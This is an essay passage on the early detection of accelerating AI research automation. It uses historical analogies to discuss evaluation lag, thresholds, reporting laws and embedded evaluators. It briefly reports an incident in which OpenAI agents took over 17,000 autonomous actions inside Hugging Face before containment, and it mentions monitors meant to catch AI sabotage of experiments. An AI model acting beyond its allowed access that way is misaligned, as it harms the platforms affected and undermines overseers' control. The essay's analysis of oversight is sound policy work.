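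More contact may not convince people, either. thezvi asks why METR's result surprised so many people when insiders had been saying for months that their private information was alarming. One possible answer is that people discounted the warnings because they also work as advertising, since investors will pay more for a company whose product is about to transform the world. The historian Timothy Burke writes in *The News* that people mostly named ruptures such as the Industrial Revolution after they had happened, and that those who proclaim one early are often trying to draw capital and power to themselves.

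A listener can partly allow for this by asking whether the speaker would have said the same thing if it were false. A company might well boast of rapid progress whether or not it was making any. It would be less likely to volunteer that its own code figure exaggerates the gain, so Anthropic's warning deserves more trust than the figure. Garton Ash reports that more than a thousand insiders, including Amodei, signed a letter asking for a deliberate slowdown. Their request is harder to judge, because a slowdown would cost a leading company revenue but might also keep its rivals behind it. Kimmel and Nimitz did not face this problem, because their codebreakers worked for the same navy and had nothing to sell.

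The 1950s lesson about fear of rivals applies almost unchanged to AI. American analysts couldn't see how many missiles the Soviet Union was building, so they assumed the worst, and the air force, which stood to gain, gave the highest numbers. AI companies can now cite their competitors as a reason to hurry, and governments can cite each other. According to METR's figures, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, compared with 1.4 times for all developers together. Anyone who assumed that every rival had sped up as much as Anthropic would probably overestimate most of them.

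Underestimates happen too, as with the Soviet bomb and DeepSeek. In each case analysts filled a gap in the evidence with an assumption about the rival. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that scientists act out a competitor's choices under the competitor's real constraints. They warn that players who don't understand how the rival thinks end up making the choices they would make themselves. Satellites could settle whether there was a missile gap because launch sites were large and didn't move. A satellite can also find a data centre, which puts an upper limit on estimates of a rival's computing power, but it can't show how much research the machines inside are doing.

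Exaggeration might also do more harm now than in 1957, when it led Americans to prepare for missiles that didn't exist. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might take or threaten pre-emptive action if it expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from an intelligence explosion. They suggest that governments agree to share information about incidents and early-warning indicators, which would replace some of the assumptions with data.

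### A detector with no fallout to catch

The air force's filter papers detected the Soviet test because the dust crossed borders and chemists could tell bomb debris from volcanic dust. Research automation leaves no such trace, since a company can do research at twice its previous speed for months before it releases a product.

The hacking incidents of 2026 did leave traces outside the companies. According to Easterly's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), a swarm of OpenAI's agents took more than 17,000 autonomous actions inside Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before Hugging Face contained them. OpenAI had the evidence in its own systems but did not realize for several days that the agents were its own. This weakens the idea that developers simply know what is happening in their systems. The incident is evidence of how well a company controls its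 agents, but little evidence of how fast its research is going.

The advice to set up monitoring early does apply to AI research automation. Strauss asked for air sampling when naval intelligence expected no Soviet bomb before 1952. McCandlish wrote in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat that Anthropic began working with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Without that early start, the first outside measurement would have come later.

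### How much an assessment misses while it runs

The lesson that applies best is that data lag behind growth. In an epidemic with a steady doubling time, a given reporting delay always makes case counts too low by the same factor. If AI progress accelerates so that its doubling time shrinks, the same delay makes the data too low by a larger factor each time.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old pace, so they made about 22 weeks of old-pace progress in that time. In the model Chan and colleagues use, progress is ten times as fast about a year and a half after AI takes over all the research. An 11-week assessment would then span 110 weeks of old-pace progress, more than two years' worth.

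Other reviews have similar delays. METR finished the testing period for its spring review of four companies on 16 March and, according to its *Featured Research*, published the review on 19 May. Its November review of Anthropic's risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July.

| Delay | Weeks | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's work at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | 11 | 22 weeks | 110 weeks (2.1 years) |
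| End of the spring testing period to publication | 9 | 18 weeks | 90 weeks (1.7 years) |
| Models of 15 July to the review of 5 November | 16 | 32 weeks | 160 weeks (3.1 years) |

The first row makes METR's findings look older than they were. The evaluators received new data while they worked, including scores for a model that finished training in September or October, so some of their evidence was only weeks old when they published. The other two rows give the actual age of the material when it was published.

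Under the model's assumptions, the efficiency of AI software would double about every two weeks once progress was ten times as fast. Taken literally, the equations then reach infinity about seven weeks later, before an 11-week assessment begun at that point could finish. Chan and colleagues say the mathematics breaks down before then, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The model is better evidence that a fixed review period can become useless than of when that would happen.

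Correcting for the delay is harder than it was in 2020. Epidemiologists could take a three-week-old count and apply a doubling time of three days. In the model, the doubling time itself shrinks. Suppose an analyst assumes that it stays at 4.5 months:

- After ten and a half months, the analyst expects efficiency to have risen 5-fold, while in the model it has risen 8-fold. That error is small enough to put down to noise.
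- After 17 months, the analyst expects a 14-fold rise, while in the model it is about 500-fold.

Evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting continuously. At ten times the old pace, they would have to report within about eight days to be as current as an 11-week review used to be. They could also use AI to work faster, as Kwa did when he had Claude check his mathematics. But they would then be relying on a model made by a company they are evaluating, and the model's errors could end up in the assessment.

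### Arguments over the analogies

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Machine Intelligence Research Institute co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. When three genuine participants sat together, someone reported the smoke in 38% of groups.

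Yudkowsky's explanation was that people look at one another to see whether worry is appropriate, and they all look calm as they do it. He thought that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave, and that nothing would do the same for human-level AI. Experts could not supply the alarm, because an invention can seem decades away even to its builders until shortly before it works. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. Experts can also be too optimistic, as Simon was in 1965. That is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because he claimed only that an expert's sense of how far off an invention is makes poor evidence, not that such inventions are always near.

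Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2021 in *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubted that fear of embarrassment explained so much, because calm neighbours are also evidence that nothing is wrong. She added that people often ignore actual fire alarms, and leave buildings without one when the signs of fire are strong enough. If so, opinion about AI could change as evidence accumulates, without a single alarm to trigger it.

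Events in 2026 partly support both Grace and Yudkowsky. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. Worry about AI is now respectable, and it became so without an alarm, as Grace would expect. But METR's evaluators still disagreed after 11 weeks with Anthropic's data, so Yudkowsky seems right that no single piece of evidence will settle the timing. Some people also still feel out of place voicing their worry. In *What times are these?*, the economic historian Adam Tooze describes feeling like a mad uncle crying fire on a panel in Berlin with sensible people whose proposals he largely agreed with.

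**February 2020.** In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. He compared people who dismissed AI because of its current mistakes with commentators who still treated COVID-19 as a remote possibility after the trend had made a pandemic obvious. His main evidence was METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete 50% of the time. He forecast that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, made the same comparison in *Something Big Is Happening*, which reached tens of millions of views. He told readers that they were at the stage where the danger still seemed overblown.

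Critics replied to Schrittwieser that a curve can look exponential at first and then level off. They also objected that METR's time horizon mostly covers software tasks and measures the task length at which models succeed only half the time. The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that Shumer gave no data for his claim that AI now builds complex software without errors. Others recalled that in 2024 independent testers had failed to reproduce the scores Shumer announced for his own model. So far the trend has held up better than the critics expected. Chan and colleagues estimate that METR's horizon originally doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

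That doesn't make the situation equivalent to February 2020. Three conditions made extrapolation reliable then:

- Epidemiologists knew the mechanism, since each infected person infects others until people change their behaviour or become immune.
- They could check it against other places, because Wuhan and then northern Italy were weeks ahead of everyone else.
- Nobody who raised the alarm was selling the virus.

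Unlike the spread of COVID, AI growth depends on companies continuing to spend, and no country has gone through an intelligence explosion first. Schrittwieser and Shumer also both work for AI companies. People who compare AI to COVID in February 2020 already know how the pandemic turned out. February 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix died of swine flu, would have seemed just as apt a comparison at the time, but the vaccine made in response turned out not to be needed. The COVID comparison is sound on one point, which is that late data understate something that is growing quickly.

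Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, makes the broadest objection to historical analogies. He argues that when people are uncertain, they turn to history for a story with a comforting end, which they often leave unstated. They compare the present to fascism, which was defeated, or to the nuclear arms race, which governments managed. When they invoke the Manhattan Project, they say less about Hiroshima. Tooze grants that a hopeful story can rally allies, but he thinks the habit hides how new the situation may be.

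He also argues that AI differs from the Manhattan Project in its political economy, because private fortunes, junk bonds and elaborate financing pay for AI, whereas the state paid for the bomb. He cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. This is a strong point because it changes a term in the alarm rule. A government that stopped AI research by mistake would lose much more than Roosevelt would have, so it needs a higher probability before it acts. Garton Ash similarly compares AI to ten separate Manhattan Projects run by competing corporations, with no equivalent of mutually assured destruction to restrain the countries involved.

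The criticism that historical analogies console people fits some analogies better than others. Schrittwieser and Shumer used history to frighten people, and Pearl Harbor, Yom Kippur and Britain's first lockdown are not comforting examples. But all these cases are reassuring in one respect, because the country survived and held an inquiry. Countries that did not survive left few inquiries to learn from. Someone who learns only from the survivors will tend to assume that a late response does damage but is still possible, and that assumption may fail if Chan and colleagues are right about the worst outcomes.

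Mint's *The end of history as a guide?* goes further, calling historical charts a sedative and recommending extrapolation from what is happening now. It compares AI progress to folding a sheet of paper that would reach the moon after 42 folds, and places AI at about fold 35. The arithmetic is right, since a tenth of a millimetre doubled 42 times is about 440,000 kilometres. But real paper gets too thick to fold after a dozen or so folds, and people disagree about whether computing power and data will similarly hold AI back. Extrapolation also relies on historical data, but it uses one short series instead of several long ones.

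Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, accepts that it is odd to look to history for guidance on something new, and recommends studying several episodes that suggest different conclusions. He compares the slow payoff of electrification, which other writers rely on, with a post-war boom that involved no radical new technology and a computer boom that ended after about ten years. His subject is productivity, but the method also suits warnings. A study that includes Pearl Harbor, where warnings were missed, should also cover the missile gap, which was a false alarm.

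### Reporting, thresholds and embedded evaluators

Under current law, some AI developers must report part of the missing evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Chan and colleagues, who also cite New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice, say that existing rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They want companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors.

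Such reports would reveal a broad trend across companies, which a study of Anthropic alone can't do, and would also show when a company stops reporting. The historical support is Imperial College's January 2020 estimate, which used three cases abroad and the number of air passengers to show that the Chinese count was far too low. The estimate worked because Thailand and Japan, which reported the cases, had little reason to hide them, whereas AI companies would be reporting on themselves.

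A reported number can also change because its definition changed. In February 2020 the Chinese province of Hubei added nearly 15,000 COVID-19 cases in a single day, mostly because officials began to count patients whom doctors had diagnosed without a laboratory test. A company could likewise make its share of AI-written code jump or fall by changing what it counts. Quarterly reports would go out of date quickly if AI research sped up, because at ten times the old pace, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years did before.

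Thresholds are supposed to settle what a number means before a crisis. The air force had one in 1949, when 50 counts a minute automatically led to more flights. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) observes that neither company it discusses has proposed values of its automation metrics that would trigger limits. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but its evaluators couldn't tell whether the company had crossed it. Measuring the wrong quantity can also hide the danger, as METR (2026) pointed out in May about watching only for full automation.

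Writing the threshold as a probability would help with uncertain measurements. METR put Anthropic's speed-up at about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. The calculations here assume, as METR did not, that this range covers 90% of the possibilities on a logarithmic bell curve. The chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is then about half, and small changes in the data will move the central estimate back and forth across the threshold. A rule that applied once there was a 10% chance of exceeding 2 would have taken effect when the central estimate was about 1.45.

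A rule like that will raise false alarms, so it should trigger only modest responses, like the air force's extra flights. For AI, a low threshold could trigger more frequent measurement and outside access, while burdensome limits on research would require stronger evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours.

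Evaluators who work inside a company would see unreleased models and could notice changes between formal reports. McCandlish describes embedded evaluators as a separate Anthropic commitment and cites METR's work as an example of their usefulness. Alsos is the closest historical support, since its scientists learned how far the German project had got by reading the project's own papers. Unlike Alsos, which arrived with an army, evaluators need the company's permission to enter.

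Embedded evaluators could also run tests, as Rochefort's unit did with the water message. The main uncertainty at Anthropic is how much of the speed-up AI has caused. To measure this, evaluators could ask randomly chosen teams to work without the newest internal model for a few weeks. In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to Anthropic now, but the programmers' misjudgment is a good reason to run such trials. A company in a race may refuse to slow down its own teams, and a few weeks might be too short to show an effect on research.

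*Comprehension Audits* adds a task that measurement alone would miss, which is checking whether people understand the research they oversee. It notes that proposals to test oversight focus more on whether automated monitors would catch an AI system sabotaging experiments. Another proposal, to study defects after the fact, would reveal problems only after they had occurred. Someone on site could find out fairly soon whether researchers can still supervise the AI by asking them to explain a result it produced.

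Access doesn't guarantee that evaluators will act on what they see. Chan and colleagues cite the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks and has kept examiners on site at the largest of them. The agency's own 2017 review found that examiners at Wells Fargo had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming sales targets, and had not followed them up properly. Employees were opening accounts without customers' permission, and the first large federal fines came only in 2016. The bank later counted up to 3.5 million such accounts. The examiners had legal powers that METR lacks, and an AI evaluator who needs the company's permission to enter and to publish has even more reason not to pursue doubtful matters.

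Warnings also have to reach someone who can act on them. Easterly proposes a weekly council where people from the AI companies and senior security officials would identify the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents. They would write down the evidence for and against it and send the result to a single White House official with the power to order tests or an emergency response. This proposal handles the delivery of warnings better than the others do. Even if progress became ten times faster, only ten weeks' worth of progress at the old pace would occur between meetings.

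Her argument for the council relies on 9/11, the Challenger shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima, all disasters whose warnings look clear in retrospect, so it provides no evidence of how often such a council would be wrong. A group that considers the most dangerous explanation every week could easily come to believe it, as many Americans came to believe in the missile gap. Easterly's requirement to list the evidence against each scenario is a partial safeguard. A council could also assign a probability to each scenario and check those estimates a few months later.
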